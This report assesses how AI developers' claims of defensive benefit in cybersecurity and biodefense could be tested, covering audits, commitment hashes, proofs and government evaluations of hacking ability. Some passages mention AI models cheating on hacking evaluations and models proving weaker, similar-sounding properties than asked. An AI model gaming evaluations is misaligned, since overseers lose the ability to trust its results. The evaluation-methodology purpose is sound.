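The claim's biggest weakness is that it gives no date. Anthropic expects the advantage to arrive "once the security landscape has reached a new equilibrium", after a transition that may be tumultuous. Without a date, someone defending the claim could attribute any rise in attacks to the transition and any fall to the equilibrium, so no result could count against it. Testing whether the advantage is "durable" requires two dates, the second after attackers have had similar models for a while. Anthropic expects many rivals to have such models by mid-2027, so 2028 is a reasonable choice for the second date.

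A testable version might then read:

> In each of 2027 and 2028, attackers will use at most half as many undisclosed flaws in products that the Glasswing launch partners scanned with the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview as in comparable products whose owners spent the same amount on Claude Opus 4.6 and their existing tools.

Anthropic has never said this, and "half" is only an example. The company might reasonably call it too strict, but it could then name its own figure. Comparable products would also be hard to find, because partners probably scanned their most important code first.

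### OpenAI and biological threats

OpenAI has made a similar promise about biology. In May 2026 it launched a programme that gives vetted organizations sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. In its announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI says it believes frontier AI "should meaningfully advantage those defenders" who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Because "should" describes an aim, no event can prove the statement false.

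A month later, OpenAI came closer to a testable claim. In its action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company accepted that people should judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures. It also promised measurements that separate promising demonstrations from validated progress. The plan gave no starting values, targets or dates.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an OpenAI partner that funds vaccine development, received access to GPT-Rosalind in May. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets the goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days to start reaching the public.

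That supplies an outcome and a number to beat, but an outbreak this year showed that these aren't enough. The Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which has no approved vaccine, began spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May. A team at Oxford University took a vaccine "from concept to clinic in just eight weeks", according to New Vision's *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab* (2026), and injected its first volunteer on 24 July. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that a trial to test whether the vaccine prevents the disease gave its first doses on 30 November. By then at least six months had passed and nearly 6,000 people had died.

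Missing the 100-day goal would count against OpenAI only if the vaccine's developers had used GPT-Rosalind on the steps that took longest. For the same reason, OpenAI could not automatically take credit for Oxford's eight weeks to a first dose. Teresa Lambe of Oxford attributed the team's progress to years of vaccine research and longstanding partnerships, and the vaccine uses the same technology as AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. If AI helps develop the next vaccine, comparing its timeline with the 326 days of 2020 would credit the AI with everything vaccine makers have learned since. Oxford's eight weeks would be a fairer comparison and much harder to beat.

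A narrower outcome makes it easier to isolate what the AI contributed. Before a clinical trial can start, someone has to write a protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will run, and CEPI has been looking into whether AI can speed this up. The version needs fixing here too, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) followed the launch of the programme within weeks and GPT-Rosalind-6 came in the autumn. A testable claim could be:

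> By 31 December 2027, CEPI-funded teams using GPT-Rosalind-6 will write trial protocols that regulators accept, and will do so in at least 30% fewer working days than similar teams with the same budget and their usual tools. Regulators will request no more corrections from the GPT-Rosalind-6 teams than from the others.

Making the claim this precise means it now covers only a small part of what OpenAI promised. A day saved on the protocol doesn't help if the trial is waiting for doses, but it can matter a great deal if the protocol is what holds up the trial. Based on totals from New Vision and CEPI, the Ebola outbreak killed roughly 40 people a day between late July and the end of November.

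Governments are now paying for this kind of work, which makes the missing details more important. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British research organization with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in credits for their own models. The announcement names the defenders, including the UK's national biosecurity centres, and gives two aims, which are to detect threats earlier and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. It gives no baseline or deadline. A public funder is in a good position to insist on a baseline and a deadline before it pays.

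### From candidates to prevented attacks

In software, the number of useful findings shrinks at each step between a model's output and any prevented harm. Multiplying the steps together gives a rough estimate of the benefit:

attacked flaws prevented = candidates × share valid × share other tools would have missed × share fixed × share installed × share attackers would have used

Each share applies only to what is left after the step before it. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic:

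1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 1.9

| Step | Invented figure | Flaws left | Final result if this share were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Valid | 0.9 | 900 | 2.1 |
| Missed by other tools | 0.5 | 450 | 3.8 |
| Fixed by the maintainer | 0.12 | 54 | 15.8 |
| Installed by users | 0.7 | 37.8 | 2.7 |
| Attackers would have used | 0.05 | 1.9 | 37.8 |

So a thousand candidates lead to about two prevented cases of attackers using a flaw. Doubling any of the figures would double the result, but some can increase much more than others. Eliminating the model's false alarms would raise the result only from 1.9 to 2.1, whereas it would rise to 15.8 if maintainers fixed everything. The last figure, the share of flaws that attackers use, indicates how much a team could gain by working on the flaws that attackers are most likely to want.

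Finding more candidates may not prevent more attacks. Anthropic described the bottleneck in its May update as the human capacity to check, report and patch. Ten thousand candidates would prevent attacks on 19 flaws if maintainers kept fixing 12% of the new valid ones. If maintainers can write only 54 fixes however many reports arrive, the share fixed drops to 1.2%, and the number of flaws protected from attack stays at 1.9.

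Averages can mislead here as well. In the example, attackers would have used 5% of the 450 new flaws, or about 23. If all 23 were among the 54 that maintainers fixed, the result would be 15.8, the same as if they had fixed all 450. If none of them were, the result would be zero. The final share therefore has to be based on the flaws that people actually fixed, rather than on a general figure for how often attackers use flaws, which could be badly wrong.

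Developers usually report the early steps, which they can count themselves. Anthropic publishes the number of candidates and the true positive rate, which its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains is the share of reviewed candidates that proved to be real flaws. It also gives the number of flaws patched upstream (629 of the 5,087 it had disclosed by 2 November, close to the invented 12%). The main counts don't include installation, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* notes that Anthropic itself points out this limit. The later steps are harder to measure because installation happens on other people's computers, finding out what other tools would have missed takes a separate experiment, and nobody can directly observe what attackers would have done.

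These gaps make the result very uncertain. Suppose every invented figure is exactly right except two: other tools would have missed between 10% and 90% of the valid flaws, and attackers would have used between 1% and 10% of those fixed. The result could then be anything from 0.08 to 6.8, a 90-fold range. Counting the candidates more carefully would not narrow that range.

The formula also simplifies by counting a flaw in a rarely used program the same as one present in every phone, and by ignoring the possibility that attackers who lose one flaw will switch to another. Whether other tools would have "missed" a flaw also depends on the deadline, since an older scanner might find a flaw in December that it missed in June. The formula leaves out other defensive uses, such as spotting a break-in under way, and doesn't subtract the harm done by attackers who use similar models.

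### Weak and strong evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | What the developer is willing to say in public | Whether it is true |
| Selected examples | That the model did something at least once | How often it fails, what it costs, or whether another tool could do the same |
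| Developer's own benchmark | That one model beats another on a set task | Whether the developer chose a flattering task or left out bad results |
| Independent test | That the ability is real when someone else checks | Whether defenders achieve more with it than with what they already have |
| Comparison on equal budget | That the model, and not extra spending, made the difference | Whether anyone fixed what it found |
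| Audited fixes | That maintainers removed real flaws from their software | Whether users installed the fixes, or attackers would have used the flaws |
| Controlled or natural experiment on outcomes | Whether defenders with the model suffered less harm than similar defenders without it | Whether other defenders, or the same ones a few years later, would see the same benefit |

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the model. In a natural experiment, circumstances divide people almost at random, for instance if a paperwork delay gives some organizations access months after others.

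Most of the evidence in Anthropic's launch announcement comes from the first three rows. Anthropic presented three selected examples and scores on benchmarks such as CyberGym, in which a model reads a description of a known flaw and tries to crash the program. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, similarly includes "beneficial capability evaluations" in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, alongside separate tests for danger. Having both in one document is useful, but a high score in medicinal chemistry does not show that the model would shorten an outbreak.

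Another weakness of security benchmarks as evidence of defensive benefit is that they mostly test attacking. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into an index of hacking ability. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly concerns defence, which has the model read reports about attackers' methods and write rules for detecting them. A high score on the others is good evidence for the developer's claim that its model could help attackers, but much weaker evidence that it will help defenders.

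The table's order is only a guide. A careful benchmark can be better evidence than a badly run experiment. An audit of fixes does not replace a comparison of tools on equal budgets, because the two cover different steps. Someone who had only the audit might credit Mythos Preview with thousands of repairs that a cheaper tool would have prompted anyway.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

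Anthropic promised to report on Glasswing within 90 days but named no result that would have counted as a disappointment. OpenAI had also named no such result for GPT-2 in 2019.

The simplest reason to write down a criterion for failure before the results arrive is that people can explain almost any result afterwards. They can read a rise in reported flaws as a sign that the model is finding more of them, or a fall as a sign that software is getting safer. Someone who commits to one reading beforehand can turn out to be wrong, which makes the result informative if they turn out to be right.

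A developer that chooses its main outcome after seeing the results can also report a success that is due to chance. Suppose it tests a useless model on ten unrelated outcomes, such as the number of break-ins, the time to write a patch and the cost of each incident, and each outcome has a 5% probability of looking like a success by chance. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer names its main outcome before the test, the probability of a false success falls to 5%.

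The criterion also has to suit the number of flaws being counted. For example, attackers might use 20 undisclosed flaws in a group of products without the model and 18 in an equal group with it. If the model had no effect and each exploited flaw were equally likely to fall in either group, a gap at least that large in the model's favour would still occur about 44% of the time. With 20 and 10, the chance would be about 5%. A test of this size could detect a halving but could not reliably distinguish a 10% improvement from chance. It therefore makes sense to define what will count as success, failure or an inconclusive result before the test starts. Otherwise the developer may call an inconclusive result promising while a critic calls it a failure.

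A test plan can allow for changes, as long as the developer dates and explains each one before seeing the results it affects. Plans may need to change because security moves quickly. Nobody planning a test in April could have foreseen the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If publishing the plan would help attackers, for example by revealing which products are in the test, the developer could publish a commitment hash of it, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws, and release the text later.

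CEPI's work on trial protocols shows that setting the standard first is practical. In *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, Wairimu (2026) describes how CEPI and the health nonprofit PATH, where Wairimu works, agreed to draw up a scorecard rather than begin with a pilot. The scorecard covered technical performance, regulatory compliance, document quality, ease of use and readiness for real trials. They then invited companies to submit AI tools and received ten proposals, which committee members scored separately before comparing their assessments. The shortlisted companies were all given the same outbreak scenario and had to produce a draft protocol, a consent form and one other document.

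The tools sped up early drafting in some places and left gaps elsewhere that experts had to fill. Wairimu gives no scores or figure for time saved, so outsiders cannot yet tell how large the benefit is. CEPI and PATH are planning a controlled pilot to measure it.

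## Who can check, and what can be checked without access

CEPI and PATH could set the rules for comparing drafting tools because ten companies wanted to take part. People who want to check a claim about a frontier AI model are usually in a weaker position because they have to ask the developer for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most testers had the same access as ordinary customers. The few with more access had usually signed confidential, one-off contracts, and the developer had a large say in what they tested, when they tested it and what they published.

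### Who gets in

Six groups could check at least part of what Anthropic claims about Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5.

| Checker | Who grants access | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | The developer, voluntarily | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Outside security firms | Anthropic, which sends them candidates | Anthropic | Anthropic |
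| Launch partners | Anthropic | The partners, with credits from Anthropic | Each partner for its own results, Anthropic for the totals |
| Academics | Nobody for a public model, Anthropic for its full hacking abilities | Universities and grants | The academics |
| Maintainers | Anthropic, partly through the Linux Foundation | Often nobody | Each maintainer, once a flaw is safe to publish |
| Competitors | Nobody for public models and published flaws | The competitor | The competitor |

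Government institutes are the most independent of the groups that get special access, because they have no product to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. For a few of these tests, developers have shared internal documents and the model's written reasoning. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough, to do most of the checking. Governments also want things from AI companies. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab depends partly on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

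Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms, which see the raw evidence, to check the model's candidate flaws and report the real ones to maintainers. Their verdicts deserve more weight than the model's own, but Anthropic chose the firms and decides which candidates to send them. They can tell whether a reported flaw is real, but not how many flaws the model missed. By November, nearly two-thirds of all reports had gone straight from Anthropic to maintainers without this check.

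Launch partners know the most, since they run the model on their own code and see what it costs, but they also have the strongest reasons to be discreet. Few companies want to announce how many serious flaws their products had, and a partner that embarrasses Anthropic might worry about losing access.

Academics can buy access to the public version of Claude Fable 5, but if they test it on hacking, they learn about its safeguards and very little about the model's underlying ability. Testing that ability requires Anthropic's approval. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours to protect researchers who test models in good faith and follow agreed practices.

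Competitors have the money and skill to test a rival's claims, and they don't need its goodwill. They can also agree to test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for the safety of their models. But each company then knows that the other will report on it, which may make both less critical.

Maintainers know their own code better than anyone else, but they may never get to use the model. Stenberg, who leads curl, recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that a Linux Foundation project offered him access and he signed the contract. Weeks later he was still waiting, and someone who already had access offered to run the scan for him. On 6 May he received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity flaw and judged three to be false positives and the fifth an ordinary bug.

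Stenberg was content with this arrangement because he had little time to experiment with the model. He was also free to publish an unflattering account, and in July he posted the full report. But he could check only the flaws the model had flagged. He couldn't rerun the scan or see whether different instructions would have found more.

### Audits with levels of assurance

Miles Brundage had worked on the general problem six years earlier, while at OpenAI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, argued that AI companies' published principles were not enough because outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. It called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims definite enough for people to judge from evidence how likely they are to be true. It proposed outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, and records of how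 developers build and test their systems. It also called on governments to pay for computing power so that academics could check companies' results.

Brundage and colleagues' 2026 proposal develops the idea of audits, in which independent experts would inspect confidential information and publish a conclusion, much as accountants do with a company's books. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an auditor could see.

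| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews with staff |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine anything that causes concern |
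| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management, enough to detect active deception |

An auditor at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They didn't think the two upper levels were feasible yet. They count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

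In an AAL-2 audit of Mythos Preview, the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, possibly including the one in which the model produced 181 working Firefox exploits. The auditor would also compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the audited model. That check would have cleared up the confusion between the early version of Mythos Preview and the stronger one that partners received.

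But the proposal is about risks: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An auditor could confirm that a model is good at hacking and that its safeguards work without checking whether it helped defenders. Part of that check would be easy to add, since an auditor with access to test logs could also look for the failed scans and poor results that developers tend to leave out. The number of attacks that customers suffered is harder to audit, because the customers, not the developer, hold those records.

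An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. They don't settle how to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they audit, and they call for urgent study of that question. Some co-authors work for organizations that test models or products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business if audits became normal.

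### Lessons from antivirus testing

Antivirus companies and the laboratories that test their products have had many of these arguments. Both belong to a nonprofit, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a laboratory to announce its test plan at least five business days before testing starts. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the laboratory may refuse. When it publishes the results, the laboratory must disclose who funded the test, any conflicts of interest, and what other services it sells to vendors.

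Vendors that choose to cooperate can check that the laboratory has set up their product correctly and can publish a comment on the result. In return, they must say whether the version under test differs from the one that ordinary customers get. AMTSO calls a version built to do especially well in tests a "golden sample".

Laboratories do test products without the vendor's approval. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records a test of products from eight companies. Only Avast and Avira took on the status that brings these rights and duties, but the laboratory still tested products from the other six, including Microsoft.

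A vendor can also mislead buyers after an honest test. AMTSO's *Reader beware when test results are used in marketing* describes companies that submit an "international" version with strong default settings, then claim its certificate for a weaker local version. AI developers could do something similar without altering the test report. A buyer can't infer much from a good result for Mythos 5 about how useful Fable 5, with its safeguards on, will be to a security team.

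The dispute between the testing company NSS Labs and the security firm CrowdStrike, now one of Anthropic's launch partners, shows what can happen when a tester and a vendor don't cooperate. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its Falcon software privately, but was unhappy with how NSS did it. NSS then decided to run a public test and obtained Falcon through another company that had a contract with CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from letting third parties use the software and prohibited "any competitive analysis".

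CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its test of CrowdStrike's Falcon and other products at a major security conference. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (US District Court for the District of Delaware, 2017), the judge refused to block the report. The judge reasoned that CrowdStrike could answer a mistaken test in public, but NSS could hardly stay in business if any vendor could block a test it disliked. The judge also cited a 2016 law that voids standard-form contract clauses that forbid customers to assess a product's performance. NSS rated Falcon 12th of 13 products and charged $2,500 for the full comparison, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

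The judge had described the NSS results as "likely true", but NSS withdrew them two years later. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS said that the test was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features on. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so it isn't perfect evidence either, but the error it describes is simple. A vendor with the right to check the configuration would probably have caught it before publication.

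In September 2018 NSS sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike and two other vendors, accusing them of conspiring to avoid independent tests. It had some reason for suspicion, since the 2019 standard names 15 members of the group that wrote it, of whom ten worked for security vendors and only two for testing laboratories. But TechTarget reported that a judge dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. NSS could have amended its complaint, but it dropped the case in December and said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced (NSS Labs, 2019).

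An AI developer has more control over such tests than CrowdStrike had. NSS needed only a customer willing to supply CrowdStrike's software. Outsiders cannot install Mythos 5, because it runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and Anthropic can cut off a customer who lends out an account. Testing a restricted model against its developer's wishes therefore requires a whistleblower, a court order or a law.

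### Vendors that stop taking part

MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs security programmes for the government and others, has tested security products since 2019. Each year its staff imitate the methods of real attackers and record what each product detects and blocks. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors. Taking part is voluntary, and Techzine reports that the number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

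Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among the vendors that did not take part in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in 2025. All three praised MITRE but said they wanted to spend the resources on their products. *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025) gives no other reason, and SentinelOne's statement (2025) is similar. Palo Alto Networks added that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds and listed other tests in which it had recently done well.

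In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part was expensive. He also said that MITRE made the test harder every year and might have gone too far, and that it had let an annual forum for consulting vendors lapse. In 2024, MITRE began recording how many alerts each product raised, so a vendor could no longer look good just by flagging everything. In 2025, it added attacks on cloud systems, which MITRE (2025) said it had never tested before.

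A vendor with a perfect score has little to gain from a harder test and may have better uses for its engineers. Buyers cannot tell which motive matters more. Some people in the industry thought the test had lost its value. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called it "vendor theater". An analyst at Forrester, quoted by SecurityWeek, warned that vendors claiming 100% were probably showing only flattering parts of the results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a competition.

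AI developers can decline to take part too, which gives them another way to hide bad results. A testing body can reduce this problem by publishing the name of every developer it invited, as AMTSO does when it names the vendors that did not take on participant status. Buyers can then at least ask why a company did not take part.

### Commitment hashes, step by step

Outsiders can check some evidence without access. Anthropic's ledger of commitment hashes, for example, lets readers confirm that the company has not rewritten a finding. The ledger uses SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a document of any length into a 512-bit code, or hash, usually written as 128 letters and digits. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

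Anthropic explains the procedure as follows:

1. Anthropic records the finding in a document with a fixed layout, since even a stray space would change the code. The document names the project and the exact version of the software, and gives the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and any severity ratings made so far. It also contains a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw.
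2. Anthropic computes the SHA-3-512 code and puts it in the ledger. Until the maintainer has heard about the flaw, readers see only this code and a date. An entry dated 1 November 2026, for example, shows a code beginning 7a7d464d009b and no details.
3. After sending the report to the maintainer, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and publishes the original document.
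5. A reader downloads the document, runs SHA-3-512 on it with any standard tool, and compares the result with the code in the ledger.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a usual disclosure window of 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the window will shrink to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic may publish sooner if a patch comes out, although it generally plans to withhold full technical details for 30 days after the patch. It may also adjust the deadlines in unusual cases, so readers can't be sure when a particular document will appear.

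If the codes match, the document has not changed since Anthropic published the hash. The ledger alone doesn't establish when that was. Anthropic says the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash or first listed it. Suppose an entry gives a commitment date of 1 March, but the oldest copy of the ledger that anyone else saved is from 1 June. A match proves only that the document existed by 1 June. If another researcher published the same flaw on 1 May, Anthropic can't use the hash to prove that it knew about the flaw first. To check the date, readers need a copy of the ledger from someone other than Anthropic, such as a web archive.

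A match also doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since anyone can hash a description of an imaginary flaw. But once Anthropic publishes the document, a programmer can install that version of the software, follow the steps and see whether it fails. Severity is harder to confirm because it depends on how people use the software. The document may contain two severity ratings, one from Claude and one from an outside firm, but the hash proves only that nobody altered them later. Anthropic also doesn't list the model's name or the cost of the search among the document's contents, so a reader can't use a matching hash to determine whether Mythos Preview or an older Claude model found the flaw.

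The hashes cannot show that the list is complete either. Anthropic makes entries for findings that it has reported or plans to report, which in November came to 7,349 out of nearly 38,000 candidates. It promises never to remove a hash, even if the finding was a mistake. However, if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn". The finding may have been wrong or already known, or Anthropic may just have edited the document and given it a new hash, so readers cannot work out an error rate by counting withdrawals.

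Outsiders can still learn a good deal by comparing the ledger with other public records. About three weeks after it opened, Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's launch was missing and that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw. Garrity also found several cases where the patch was older than Anthropic's report to the maintainer. Someone else may have found those flaws first, in which case Anthropic's reports prevented nothing. Garrity needed no access to the model, and a reader can repeat most of the checks in an afternoon.

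### Machine-checked proofs

Hashes protect a record of flaws that a model found. A mathematical proof can go further and establish that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, because it can cover every possible input within stated limits, while testing covers only some. A small program called a proof checker verifies each logical step, so the reader has to trust the checker but not the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

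Such proofs used to take years of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. A verified compiler called CompCert took about three person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

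These proofs are unusually good evidence of defensive work because outsiders can run the checker themselves, and because a proof rules out flaws that nobody has found yet. But each proof establishes only the property stated precisely in its specification. For example, Anthropic reports a proof that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error. The proof doesn't cover inputs above a set size, programs that run several tasks at once, or programs that call the library in ways the test programs don't. It also doesn't rule out logic flaws, such as a login check that accepts the wrong password.

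A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification is the right one. A model that cannot easily prove a useful property might prove a weaker one that sounds similar, and the checker would accept it. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about AI-written proofs, describes a defence against this. The author keeps the statements in a separate folder, uses two tools to confirm that each proof establishes exactly the statement in that folder, and asks human experts to approve the statements. The experts then need to read only a few pages, while the computer checks the thousands of lines of proof.

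Even with a perfect specification, a proof covers only one version of the code. When maintainers change the library, somebody has to update the proof and run the checker again, and the updated proof doesn't protect people who still use an older version.

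## Testing the model's abilities independently

Hashes and proofs let outsiders check particular parts of a model's work. To judge what the model could do with new software, someone has to set it tasks and count how many it completes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several universities and a number of security companies have tested Mythos Preview or its rivals this way. Their tests give a fairly good measure of the models' ability to attack computers, but a much weaker one of their ability to defend them.

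### How testers measure hacking ability

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) come from competitions for human hackers. The tester hides secret text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it returns the text, so scoring is simple. But a CTF usually tests one skill at a time, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and it is built to have a way in. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models did 3.5 to 6 times worse at exploiting real published flaws than at CTFs.

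A cyber range is a simulated network with a complete route of attack built into it. AISI's range "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model has to plan ahead and keep track of what it has learned, because one failed step can block all the later ones. The model starts inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in.

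Other benchmarks test whether the model can write a working exploit for a known flaw. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and earns credit for up to 16 abilities, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

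ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, but gives credit only for running code. According to Anthropic, researchers at four universities and institutes built it, with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI notes that the published ExploitGym scores were measured with standard security protections switched off, whereas ExploitBench leaves them on. A success on ExploitGym is therefore weaker evidence than one on ExploitBench that the model could attack an up-to-date computer.

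Competitions can test repair as well as attack. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and fix them without human help. A working patch earned more points than a demonstration of the flaw, and wrong submissions lowered a team's score. By DARPA's count, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, and they also found 18 real flaws. Team Atlanta won, and Trail of Bits, which later helped found Patch the Planet, came second.

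This format is much closer to a defender's job than a CTF is, but it has drawbacks as evidence about a model. The totals combine all seven teams, so no single system necessarily did that well. Each team also built its system from language models, fuzzers and its own code, so it is hard to tell how much any one model contributed.

### What the British and American institutes found

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* presented the first government results on the model in April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

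The simulated network had no security staff, few of the tools that companies use to detect intruders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

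AISI then received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Because ten attempts is a small sample, a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour would occur about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones. However, no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which strengthens the case that the model had improved.

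The results also depend on how long the tester lets the model work. AISI limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes, and scores were still rising at that limit. IAPS, a policy institute, notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that raising AISI's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. An attacker who can pay for more tokens could therefore do better than the test suggests. Cheating, by contrast, can make a model look more capable than it is. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers need to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

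CAISI published figures for Mythos Preview while assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. GPT-5.5 did better on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%.

The gap on ExploitBench is more than ten times its standard error, the usual measure of how much a result might vary by chance. On CTF-Archive the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. So CAISI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview is better at exploiting V8, and weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at CTFs. Small differences between published scores also deserve caution because the test set-up affects them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in this report and 24% in another that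 CAISI helped write the same month.

CAISI switched off the developers' outer safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do. The scores are therefore a better guide to what a vetted security team gets than to what an ordinary customer gets.

Outside testers can also correct for a developer's choice of benchmarks. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. DeepSeek had reported scores close to those of the best American models, but CAISI found that the model did worse on several tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including CTF-Archive.

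### Epoch AI's combined index

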